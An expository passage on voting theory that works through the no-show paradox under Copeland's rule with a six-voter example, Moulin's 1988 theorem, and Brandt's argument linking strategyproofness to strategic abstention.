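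Faliszewski and colleagues acknowledge that it matters how often the problems are hard, but they argue that worst-case results have to come first and that existing studies of frequency relied on special assumptions about the ballots. Their argument justifies proving such theorems, but it doesn't give election officials a reason to rely on them as a defence. Hardness would be an even poorer defence for the Banks rule, because just checking whether a candidate has won can be hard.

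### The no-show paradox

A voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting. Suppose six people vote under Copeland's rule with α = 1/2, and ties for first place are broken in the fixed order D, A, B, C.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | A-B-C-D |
| 2 | B-C-D-A |
| 2 | D-A-B-C |
| 1 | A-B-D-C |

A beats B and C, B beats C and D, D beats A, and C and D tie at 3 to 3. A and B lead with two points each, ahead of D with one and a half, so A wins the tie-break. A seventh voter then also submits A-B-D-C. This changes only the result between C and D, which D now wins by 4 to 3. D now has two points as well and wins the tie-break, so the seventh voter's honest ballot has changed the winner from their first choice to their third.

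This is the *no-show paradox*. Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates and enough voters, it affects every rule that always names one winner and always elects a Condorcet winner. A better tie-break therefore cannot remove it. Supporters of such a rule have to either accept that voting can occasionally give a voter a worse result than staying home, or give up on always electing the Condorcet winner.

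Moulin's proof requires a single winner. Without the tie-break, the seventh ballot changes the Copeland winners from A and B to A, B and D. The voter would be better off abstaining under Fishburn's comparison, but Kelly's comparison does not rank these two sets. If members of the top cycle must beat every candidate outside it, the seventh ballot reduces it from all four candidates to A, B and D, removing the voter's last choice.

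Brandt explains why, for rules that use only majority results, strategyproofness under Kelly's comparison also ensures that voters can't gain by abstaining. Suppose a voter would gain by abstaining. Duplicating every ballot changes no majority result. If one of the voter's two copies then submits the reverse of their ranking, the two copies cancel out, which has the same effect as both abstaining. The copy who reversed the ranking has gained from a false ballot, which strategyproofness rules out.

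The top cycle and the uncovered set still protect against strategic abstention when voters may rank candidates as equals, as Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer report from earlier work, but they no longer protect against false ballots.
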